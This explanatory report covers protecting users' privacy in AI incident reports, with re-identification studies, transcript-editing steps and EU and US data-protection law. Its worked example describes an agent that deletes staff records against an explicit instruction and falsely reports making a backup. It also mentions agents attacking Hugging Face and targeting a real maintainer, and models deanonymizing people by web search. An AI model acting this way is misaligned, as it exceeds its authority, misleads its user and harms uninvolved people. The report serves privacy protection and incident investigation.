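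An agent's memory can bring details from other conversations into a log. A log about a deleted spreadsheet might include a diagnosis the user mentioned months earlier, because the product had saved it as a fact about them.

Many of the people in these records never used the model. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found private emails that users had pasted in word for word, and a request for a recommendation letter that included a student's mark. Agents can also involve people who don't know the user. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model targeted the maintainer of a real software project, who had nothing to do with the test. Deleting the maintainer's name from the log wouldn't hide who they are, because anyone who knows the project can look up who runs it.

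### How often personal details appear

*Trust No Bot*, an early attempt to measure personal details in user conversations, examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models. A commercial detector found personal identifiers in more than 70% of the queries, although WildChat's curators had already run a tool to remove them.

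That figure is probably too high, because the detector also flagged the names of fictional characters and mistook some code for web addresses. But almost 15% of the queries touched on sensitive subjects, such as drug use or sexual preferences, which users would want to keep private and which such detectors aren't built to find.

Newer studies use complete chat histories that people have donated. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 138,000 conversations from 300 users in the United States and four European countries. By mid-2025 most of these users were disclosing personal data, and the kinds of data grew more varied over time. Health and finance were the most common topics.

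*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of the messages with personal information, a quarter concerned work or education, and 1.9%, or about 8,000, contained account credentials.

Health information is common too. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied donated histories from the same four countries and found it in 21% of 179,057 conversations and 41% of 7,051 memory entries. Users had asked ChatGPT to save fewer than 5% of those entries. The definition of health information was broad and could include an age given with a question about exercise. Zaman and Hoque scored 82% of the memory entries as no privacy risk, so far fewer than 41% contained serious disclosures.

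All three studies relied on language models to label the data, and all used volunteers. People with the most to hide are probably less likely to donate their chat histories.

### Identifying people after the names are gone

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that language models could infer a person's location, occupation and income from clues in the person's Reddit posts. Newer models with web search can often find the person's name as well.

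In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from summaries of their posts. All of the users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. A model summarized each person's posts, the researchers removed names, usernames and links from the summary, and the agent then searched the web for the person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts openly are easier to find than most.

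Interviews more closely resemble the text in an incident report. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details removed, in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published work. Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 by name, although they had to judge the matches by hand.

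Scientists are unusually easy to identify because their papers describe their projects. Across all 1,250 interviews, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. This is a better guide to the risk for an ordinary user than the 67% from Hacker News. But people in incident reports may be easier to identify than ordinary users, because something unusual has happened to them and they may have posted about it.

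Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the real interviewees to check guesses against, so Wen and Li wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had discussed their jobs publicly on Reddit. The five best model setups each identified the person behind a little under half of the interviews. The researchers then took 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 setups had identified the person, and edited them in several ways.

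| Edit | Average share of interviews identified |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original clean-up | 75% |
| Names of people, places and organizations masked | 62% |
| Names masked and the text paraphrased | 46% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34% |

The best guesser matters more than the average one, as with a panel of human readers. After masking, at least one setup still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. People were identifiable from ordinary wording, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of time. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of anonymization tools, similarly found that the tools caught most direct identifiers but only slightly reduced the risk from details that the text implied.

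Wen and Li caution that their subjects had all put information about themselves online, so the percentages don't apply to the general population.

Wrong guesses can do harm too. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which users stated facts such as their age or gender, then asked a model to infer those facts from the remaining messages. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, often because it took technical questions as a sign that the user was male. It didn't identify the correct age group for any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. A reader who used such a tool to identify an employee in a report could easily accuse the wrong person.

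### Six steps for editing a transcript

1. **Ask whether anyone needs the text.** A description is enough for many reports. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Zhu and colleagues built, shows optional questions only when they are relevant, and refuses to accept child sexual abuse material at all, sending reporters to the authorities instead. Staff should ask for the text only when the exact wording matters or someone has to replay it.
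2. **Cut to the relevant turns.** Start with the instruction that the model broke and stop once the outcome is clear. Before cutting earlier turns, check them for anything that could explain the failure. Developers often hold much more than this. When a Claude user clicks thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026).
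3. **Remove direct identifiers.** Replace each name with a label, such as "Employee 1", and use the same label throughout so that readers can follow who is who. Use new labels in the next report, or readers could connect the two. Tell the owner of any password to change it, because other copies of the log may exist.
4. **Generalize indirect identifiers.** Turn a job title into a type of work, a town into a region, and clock times into minutes since the start.
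5. **Try to identify the people.** Give the draft to several models with web search, since one may succeed where another fails. Two of the five best setups in Wen and Li's test used open-weight models, which a clearinghouse can run itself. Staff should also read the search results. When Wen and Li told models to protect privacy, the models had already retrieved the person's name in 37% of the cases where they declined to give it.
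6. **Seal the original.** Encrypt it, require a written reason and a second person's approval to open it, and record every access.

If staff can reach the user, they should invite the user to edit the draft too. *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, found that letting participants use AI to revise their chatbot interviews reduced personal disclosures without hurting data quality. The user may also know which harmless-looking detail would identify them.

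The sixth step can be difficult when the developer doesn't hold the original. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a service, which was due to begin rolling out in the fall, that stores some business customers' data in cloud systems the customers control. A clearinghouse might have to ask these customers, as well as Anthropic, to preserve the log.

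### A worked example

Suppose an office agent wrongly deletes staff records. The people and the company in this log are invented.

| Log entry | Original | Version for other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 2 March, 9:14. "I'm the only payroll clerk at Marrow Point Ferries and I start chemo on Thursday. Merge the duplicate staff records before then. Don't delete anything without asking me. The database password is heron4471." | Start. A user at a small employer gives a personal reason for wanting duplicate staff records merged within two days. "Don't delete anything without asking me." The request includes a password. |
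| Memory | Dana Whitlock, 52. Has breast cancer. Reports to Colin Reyes. | Removed. It held personal facts and no instructions. |
| File opened | 9:16. Amir Osei, deckhand. Disputed claim for a back injury. | After 2 minutes. Employee 1's personnel file. |
| Action | 9:17. Deleted 212 records, including Amir Osei's. Sent no request for approval. | After 3 minutes. Deleted about 200 records, including Employee 1's. Sent no request for approval. |
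| Final message | 9:18. Told Dana that it had merged the duplicates and saved a backup first. | After 4 minutes. Told the user that it had merged the duplicates and saved a backup first. |
| Backup system | No backup created. | No backup created. |

The editor kept one sentence of the request word for word because investigators need it to decide whether the agent broke an instruction. The sentence is unlikely to identify the user, since thousands of people could have written it. The edited version also keeps the order and speed of the agent's actions, and the false statement about the backup. From the label "Employee 1", investigators can tell that the agent had opened one of the files it later deleted, which might help explain the mistake.

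Suppose an earlier draft had described the user as "the only payroll clerk at a ferry company". That description contains no names, but a model could search for small ferry companies and then look for their payroll staff on LinkedIn. Changing it to "a user at a small employer" removes almost nothing useful to other developers.

It is harder to decide whether to remove the mention of the user's illness. If the agent rushed because the user was about to start treatment, the reason for the deadline might help explain the incident. The edited version replaces the illness with an unspecified personal reason. An investigator who suspects that the illness mattered can ask to open the original and replay the request with and without that detail.

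Dana's manager will probably recognize the incident whatever the editor cuts, because losing 212 staff records in a minute is rare. But he may not know her diagnosis, and Amir's colleagues may not know about his injury claim. Editors should therefore remove sensitive facts even when they can't hide whom the report is about.

### Redaction, paraphrase and synthetic substitutes

Stronger editing usually destroys more of the information that made the text worth sharing. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) measured how well different kinds of editing hid speakers' identities and how much useful information was lost. They edited 53 of Anthropic's published interviews, all of which models had already linked to particular people, and had three AI models try to identify the speakers again.

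| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Useful detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic masking of names and similar identifiers | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| Rewriting by a model with a short instruction | 11 to 18 | 87% |
| Masking risky passages, then rebuilding them | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
| Random word changes at the most private setting | 0 | 0% |

"Useful detail" here means facts about the speaker's background paired with what the speaker said, which a social scientist would want. An incident investigator cares more about the agent's actions and may not need the speaker's background at all. The best methods might therefore remove less useful information from an incident report than from an interview, though nobody seems to have tested this.

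**Redaction** preserves the most evidence, because the remaining words are original and an investigator can quote them and check them against the sealed copy. It protects against a casual reader, but the results above show that masking names gives little protection against a model that can search the web. Redaction can also prevent a replay from reproducing the incident, because a model may respond differently to "[NAME]" than to a real name.

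Paraphrasing hides distinctive phrases and spelling habits as well as names, but a small change in wording can change who appears to be at fault. If "Don't delete anything without asking me" became "The user wanted to be consulted about deletions", a reader might think the agent had misread a vague preference. An editor can avoid this by paraphrasing everything except the sentence in dispute.

The results also depend on the rewriting model's instructions. When Li and colleagues used a detailed prompt that also listed what to preserve, the rewrite kept 97% of the useful detail, but the models identified 23 to 33 speakers, about twice as many as with the short instruction.

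**Synthetic reconstruction** replaces some or all of the real text with invented material. In the partial version that Li and colleagues tested, a model finds the passages that could identify someone, writes several replacements, and picks the set that reveals the least. A fully synthetic version of the ferry log might have a florist asking an agent to merge duplicate supplier records, with the same deadline and deletion rule.

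Synthetic text can still identify real people, though. Wen and Li's test used only synthetic interviews, which human judges couldn't tell from real ones. The interviews were built from facts about real people, so the best models could still identify nearly half of them. A safe substitute should be built around the failure being reported, with an invented person in place of the real one.

Changing a few details of a real transcript gives weaker protection. Some models in the same test attributed the resulting contradictions to transcription errors and still identified the right person. False details can also point to a real person who wasn't involved in the incident.

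A synthetic transcript can't prove what happened, so a court or an auditor would still need the original. It can be very useful to engineers, though, if it triggers the same failure. To check this, the developer could run both versions 20 times in a test environment. If the agent deleted records without asking in 12 runs of the original and 11 of the synthetic version, the substitute would be good enough to share. If it did so in only 2 runs of the synthetic version, the editor would have removed a detail that contributed to the failure, possibly the mention of an illness.

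### Cluster-level summaries

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, summarizes many conversations at once so that analysts don't have to read any of them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. The system discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations.
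4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the final clusters. They call this an empirical result, not a formal guarantee like the one differential privacy provides.

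*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of the system using invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew a user's age, gender and one symptom could recover the user's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The success rate fell as the number of conversations grew.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In a later privacy audit that Anthropic commissioned, testers couldn't re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an attacker with the abilities they had assumed. The two results are compatible because a system can withstand the attacks that auditors try but fail against a stronger one.

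Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a more cautious way to share the results. Three outside research groups designed studies, but Anthropic ran the tool and gave them only aggregate data. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing it. A clearinghouse could ask a developer to do the same.

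A cluster summary is almost useless for investigating a single incident. Dana's conversation might end up in a cluster called "Merge duplicate business records", with no sign that anything had gone wrong. If the tool looked specifically for agents that deleted data without permission, it might find too few cases to meet the minimum cluster size and discard them all. If the failure is common enough, the tool can show roughly how many other users it affected, which a single transcript can't. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations would cost only about $49.

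### Protecting the user without hiding the company

An edit that protects the user's identity may still leave the developer identifiable. Cluster summaries are the extreme case, since they give users strong protection but Anthropic publishes them under its own name.

The same thing can happen by accident in a redacted log. In the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Hoque studied, the files recorded memory updates under the label "bio". If an editor deleted everything Dana wrote but left that label in place, a reader who knew ChatGPT's file format could probably tell whose product it was. Changing the label to "memory update" would give an investigator the same information. Users can also reveal the developer by addressing the model by name or asking about a feature that only one product has.

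Paraphrasing sometimes removes both personal details and wording that could identify the developer. In the ferry log, describing the agent's final message instead of quoting it removes Dana's name and the model's phrasing. This works better when a person writes the description, because a model's habits of word choice can remain after another model rewrites the text.

A report can just as easily hide the developer but identify the user. For example, "An AI agent deleted 212 staff records at Marrow Point Ferries" could describe any developer's product, but people at the ferry company would know who had been using it.

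Staff therefore need to test each draft twice, once to see whether the user can be identified and once to see whether the developer can. Models with web search are good at finding a user such as a payroll clerk, while people who know the industry are better placed to recognize a developer. The last-minute search for new disclosures should also cover users' own posts. If Dana had complained online about the deleted records and named the product, someone could identify both her and the developer with one search.

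## Data-protection duties when a report contains user data

Even a carefully edited transcript may contain personal data, so a developer needs a legal basis for sending it to anyone. For example, the log of the office agent that deleted 212 staff records contains details of Dana's cancer and Amir's injury claim. Suppose that Marrow Point Ferries, the invented company in that example, is in Ireland and buys the agent from an American developer. The developer might send the log to the EU's AI Office or to an independent clearinghouse, which might later publish a few sentences about it.

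### The developer's own copy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the "controller", the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. A "processor" handles data on the controller's instructions. When someone chats through a personal account, the developer is normally the controller. When someone uses an office product at work, the employer is usually the controller and the developer is its processor. If a ferry company's staff use such a product, the developer can't send their log to a clearinghouse just because other engineers would learn from it. The developer needs the ferry company's agreement or a legal duty of its own to share the log.

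The GDPR treats accidental loss of personal data as a breach, so the ferry company must separately notify the Irish data-protection authority within 72 hours unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

Every use of personal data also needs one of six legal bases. Four of them could support an incident report.

| Legal basis | Where it fits | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal obligation | a report that EU or national law requires | covers only what the duty calls for; a duty under California law doesn't count |
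| Public task | a government clearinghouse analyzing reports | the task needs a basis in EU or national law |
| Legitimate interests | a voluntary report, or a private clearinghouse's analysis | the sharing must be necessary, and the person's own interests must not outweigh it |
| Consent | a user who agrees to share a conversation | the user can withdraw it, and employees can rarely refuse their employer freely |

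Data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects need a further justification, such as the user's explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law, with safeguards. EU judges have read these categories to include facts that reveal such information indirectly, so "I start chemo on Thursday" clearly counts as health data.

The duty to report AI incidents probably does not supply the extra justification needed to include sensitive data, such as a user's illness. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, widened an explicit permission to use sensitive data for finding and correcting bias. The Act's articles on incident reports contain no such permission. The developer should leave the illness out unless it helps explain what went wrong.

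### Reporting to the AI Office

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to give the AI Office "relevant information" about serious incidents and possible remedies. Under Article 73, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, normally report to national authorities.

A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the loss of the staff records might count as such a breach, though that is debatable.

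Sources give different start dates for Article 73. An online copy of the law, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, gives 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The dates differ because the 2026 amendments postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but not Article 73 itself. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The reporting duty formally began in August 2026, but the classification rules it depends on aren't yet in force, so the later dates are the better practical guide.

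The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 55, 73 and 78, but they did change where some reports on high-risk systems go. A company that built both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it will generally report to the AI Office, which must pass the relevant information to a national authority. The developer can therefore expect at least two offices to read such a report.

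Neither article routinely calls for a transcript. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks company safety practices, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for the timeline, the harm, the chain of events and the root cause. The developer can describe all of these without quoting Dana, which matters because the GDPR's data minimization rule limits a report to the personal data it needs.

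Article 78 governs what officials do next. They must:

- protect trade secrets and other confidential information;
- ask only for data that are strictly necessary;
- delete data once they no longer need them.

The article also binds anyone else "involved in the application" of the Act. That phrase would cover an outside expert the AI Office hires, but probably not a private clearinghouse that receives a voluntary copy. The clearinghouse would have to promise confidentiality by contract.

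Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office may use information it collects with its investigative powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the Act. It isn't clear that this limit also covers information a company volunteers. Confidentiality doesn't guarantee anonymity either, because the office must publish its decision with the company's name when it finds that one of these companies has broken the rules.

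### Sending a copy to an independent clearinghouse

No EU law requires the developer to send the log to a private clearinghouse, so the most likely legal basis for sharing it is legitimate interests. Preventing other agents from deleting records is a good reason to share. But the developer must also show that sharing personal data is necessary, and sharing the full log isn't necessary if other developers could learn the same lesson from the edited version. The ferry company, as data controller, would have to make or approve this judgment.

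Once the clearinghouse decides how to use the log for its own analysis, it becomes a controller too. It must set a retention period and justify it, because the GDPR bans keeping identifiable data longer than necessary but doesn't specify a fixed period. One reasonable rule would be to delete the transcript 90 days after publishing the lesson but keep the lesson.

If the clearinghouse is in the United States, the GDPR's rules on transfers abroad also apply. The EU–US Data Privacy Framework covers only organizations that certify under it, which a California agency can't do. Such an agency would need an arrangement between public authorities or one of the GDPR's narrow exceptions. A private clearinghouse could sign the EU's standard contractual clauses, which would bind it to European protections.

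### When coded data stop being personal

The developer could replace Dana's name with a code, such as "User 417", and keep the key. Lawyers call this pseudonymization. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's highest court considered whether coded data are still personal when the recipient doesn't have the key.

The case began when the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments about compensation. It passed some of the comments, in coded form, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them about this.

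The ruling of 4 September 2025 settled three points, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release:

- A personal opinion is information about the person who holds it.
- Coded data aren't personal data for everyone in every case, because coding may effectively stop a recipient from identifying the person.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the original controller knew when it collected them. The SRB had that duty whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

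Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the judgment as supporting a relative test, under which the same file can be personal data for one organization and not for another. The case arose under the data-protection rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data the same way.

Whether a clearinghouse that holds no user accounts has data-protection duties for a log containing user data depends on what else is in the log and what the clearinghouse can do with it.

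| Recipient and version | Could it identify Dana? | Personal data in its hands? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse, edited log with a code | no, if a serious search fails to find her | probably not |
| Clearinghouse, full wording with only names removed | yes, by searching for the payroll clerk of a small ferry company | yes |
| AI Office, edited log with a code | yes, if it can order the developer to hand over the key | probably |
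| Dana's manager, reading a detailed public account | yes, from memory | yes |

Under the GDPR, data is anonymous only if no one can be identified from it by means "reasonably likely" to be used, considering cost, time and available technology. In Lermen and colleagues' experiment, searching for a person with an AI agent cost $1 to $4, so a clearinghouse can't dismiss that method as too expensive. A log that passes the test this year could fail it when better models appear, so staff should repeat the test for any log they keep.

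The last row of the table matters when the clearinghouse publishes. The same court held in a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers that data can be personal for the organization that supplies them if the recipient can identify someone. The clearinghouse therefore can't treat an account as anonymous just because it can't identify Dana itself, since Dana's manager might read the account and recognize Dana. A sentence such as "Require an agent to get approval before it deletes records" contains no personal data, so it could stay online after the clearinghouse deleted the log.

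The ruling on notice also means that whoever is the controller must tell users that incident reports may go to a clearinghouse, even if the clearinghouse will never know who they are. The obvious way to do this is to add a line to the privacy notice naming the type of recipient.

No later legislation had changed the definition of personal data by late October 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that information should not count as personal for an organization that lacks reasonable means of identifying the person, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*. This bill was separate from the similarly named AI amendments. The member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, and the European Parliament had not yet settled its position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A working paper from the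 Council of the European Union proposes asking Europe's data-protection authorities to explain when coding is good enough. That explanation would help clearinghouses more than a new definition would.

### American limits on handing over messages

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the Stored Communications Act of 1986 could block the same transfer. The act (18 U.S.C. § 2702) bars certain communications providers from knowingly giving the contents of users' messages to "any person or entity". It has no exemption for coded or redacted messages, so removing Dana's name wouldn't by itself make the transfer legal.

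The law has several exceptions, and consent is the most useful one. The sender or recipient of a message can agree to its disclosure. When the provider stores or processes data for a customer, the customer can agree instead. The developer could therefore ask Marrow Point Ferries for permission, which it would probably need under the GDPR anyway.

The emergency exception is much narrower. A provider may give a government body the relevant messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. This fits the imminent risks that California requires developers to report within 24 hours, but not an incident that is already over. The Act defines "governmental entity" as a US federal, state or local body, so the exception doesn't cover disclosures to a private clearinghouse or the EU's AI Office.

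Many of the best-known incidents of 2026 would raise fewer of these problems. The Act covers services offered to the public, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, without instructions from a customer. A developer can share its own test prompts, though it should still check the log for other people's messages that the agents copied.

### Whether the act covers chatbots

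According to Lawfare, the Stored Communications Act covers two kinds of provider: electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing. Congress wrote these definitions decades before ChatGPT and similar products existed.

Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that AI companies fit at least one category and that both prompts and replies count as contents. Courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication for more than 20 years, even though only a computer answers. A federal agent's application for a warrant to OpenAI also cited the Act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an older form.

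Other specialists tend to agree. Panelists in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots probably fall into both categories. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* lists OpenAI among the companies the parent statute covers.

The main argument against coverage comes from a July 2024 decision by a California appeals court, which ruled that the Act didn't protect messages held by Snap and Meta because the companies' terms let them use the contents for their own business purposes. The Act's rule for remote computing applies only if the provider isn't authorized to access the contents for anything beyond storage and processing. A chatbot company that trains its models on users' conversations might lose coverage for the same reason, though it might still be covered for business customers whose data it promises not to use for training.

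The California Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, so a developer should check the case's status before relying on it. Congress could also settle the question. PolicyRisk's summary *S4649* describes a Senate bill that would extend the law to communications a provider stores, holds or maintains in any way.

Until then, a developer would be wise to act as if the law applied. OpenAI already tells law enforcement that it will release user content only in response to a valid warrant or equivalent, as Pfefferkorn reports. Users who relied on that policy would be surprised if the company attached their conversations to a voluntary incident report.

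### Sending a summary instead

A summary is safer than a transcript, but it isn't automatically exempt. The law defines "contents" as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A close paraphrase of Dana's request could meet that definition, though a description of how the product failed is much less likely to.

| What the developer sends | To a US government agency | To a private clearinghouse |
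|---|---|---|
| "Our agent can delete records without the approval it was told to get." | probably allowed | probably allowed |
| "A payroll clerk asked our agent to merge duplicates before her medical treatment." | risky without consent | risky without consent |
| The customer's account name and login times | needs an exception, such as consent | allowed under this act |
| The transcript, with or without names | needs consent, an emergency or another exception | needs consent or another exception |

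The table applies to developers that the Act covers. California's form requires only a short statement of what happened, so a developer can complete it with something like the first row.

### California's privacy rules

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers larger for-profit businesses and protects state residents. It excludes state agencies and, generally, nonprofits, so it would constrain the developer more than the clearinghouse. The Act requires the developer's use, storage and sharing of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose.

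Most of the Act does not apply to de-identified information, which nobody could reasonably link to a particular person. The company must also take steps to keep the information that way, publicly promise not to re-identify anyone, and bind recipients by contract to the same rules. The company may still try to identify people to check whether its de-identification worked. The contract should state who may run such tests, because otherwise the clearinghouse could breach it by testing a draft.

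A separate law, the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act, restricts the state's own agencies. If a service provider voluntarily gives an agency a user's electronic communications, the agency must destroy them within 90 days unless it has the sender's or recipient's specific consent, a court order, or one of a few other grounds. If a developer attached a customer's transcript to a report on 4 January 2027, Cal OES might have to destroy it by 4 April, nine months before its next annual report. Staff would need to record what they learned from it before then. It is unclear whether an attachment to a mandatory report counts as voluntary, but the form doesn't require attachments, so Cal OES should probably assume that it does.

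### Keeping evidence and deleting user data

Suppose the agent deletes the staff records on 2 March, the developer notices on 20 March, and Dana asks the developer to erase her conversations on 25 March. Investigators can't check whether the agent ignored her instruction if the developer erases everything, but keeping everything means holding months of medical details unrelated to the incident.

The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data that an organization needs for legal claims or must keep under EU or national law. Neither exception justifies keeping Dana's whole history. The developer could seal a copy of the relevant log, delete her other conversations on the ferry company's instructions, and explain to her what remains and why. It could review the sealed copy every six months. California's consumer law also lets a company refuse a deletion request when it needs the data to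 fix certain errors or meet a legal duty.

Several retention periods can apply to the same incident:

- The AI Act will require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but the amendments postponed this rule until December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short to catch an attack that builds up gradually.
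- Companies that sign the EU code of practice must keep incident documentation for at least five years. An incident file can meet that requirement without every conversation from the same week.
- The AI Office can order certain companies to retain data that it considers necessary for checking compliance.
- In American courts, a company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence, even if its normal policy is to delete it.

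The developer should preserve the relevant log as soon as it detects an incident. If it deletes conversations after 30 days and takes 40 days to notice a problem, it will already have deleted the log.

### The order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, filed in December 2023, shows how far a court can override a company's deletion policy. Other news publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

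In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included conversations that users had erased, which the company normally removes within 30 days. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September.

The publishers also asked to examine 120 million stored conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that seemed relevant. On 7 November Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. In December Wang refused to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

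In considering users' privacy, both judges relied on the smaller sample, OpenAI's editing, and a protective order that limits who can see the conversations and how those people can use them. The order is important because editing alone may not hide who the users are.

OpenAI was the defendant, and the publishers had to show that the conversations were relevant to their claims, so the order doesn't mean that anyone can obtain ChatGPT logs. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) explains that the Stored Communications Act restricts subpoenas served on providers that aren't parties to a lawsuit.

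A clearinghouse may have less legal protection than the developer against a subpoena for a user's conversation. It doesn't provide a communications service, so the Stored Communications Act probably wouldn't protect its copy of the transcript. A plaintiff who couldn't get the conversation from the developer might try the clearinghouse instead. If staff had already deleted the transcript on schedule, the clearinghouse would have nothing to produce, but staff couldn't start deleting after a subpoena arrived.

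### Checklist for the developer

| Before sending a report | Settled or contested? |
|---|---|
| Work out whether you or your customer is the controller. | Settled that someone must be; the contract and the facts decide who. |
| Choose a legal basis for each recipient. | Settled for reports that EU law requires. For voluntary reports, the balance of interests is contested. |
| Remove health and other sensitive data, or get explicit consent. | Settled that you need an extra justification. Contested whether a duty to report incidents supplies it. |
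| Tell users that a clearinghouse may receive coded data. | Settled by *EDPS v SRB* for the original controller. |
| Get consent before sending message contents to anyone in the United States. | Contested whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. Valid consent solves the problem either way. |
| Use the emergency exception only for danger of death or serious injury, and only for US government bodies. | Settled, if the Act covers you. |
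| Freeze the relevant log and keep deleting unrelated data on schedule. | Settled that you must preserve evidence for an expected lawsuit. Contested how much you need to keep. |

### Checklist for the clearinghouse

| Before accepting or publishing a transcript | Settled or contested? |
|---|---|
| Ask for a summary first, and record why you need anything more. | Settled under the GDPR's rule on data minimization. |
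| Leave the key to any codes with the developer, and test whether you can identify the user without it. | Settled that identifiability matters. Contested how hard you must try. |
| Arrange a lawful transfer before receiving personal data from the EU. | Settled. |
| Promise confidentiality by contract. | Settled that Article 78 binds the AI Office. Contested whether it reaches a private clearinghouse. |
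| Set a deletion date for each transcript. | Settled that EU data need a limit; the length is a judgment. |
| If you are a California agency, apply the 90-day rule to customer messages. | Settled for voluntary disclosures by service providers. Contested for attachments to mandatory reports. |
| Plan for a subpoena. | Settled that courts can demand stored logs. Contested whether the Stored Communications Act protects your copy. |
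| Test the public summary on people who know the user. | Settled that a summary can contain personal data even without names. |
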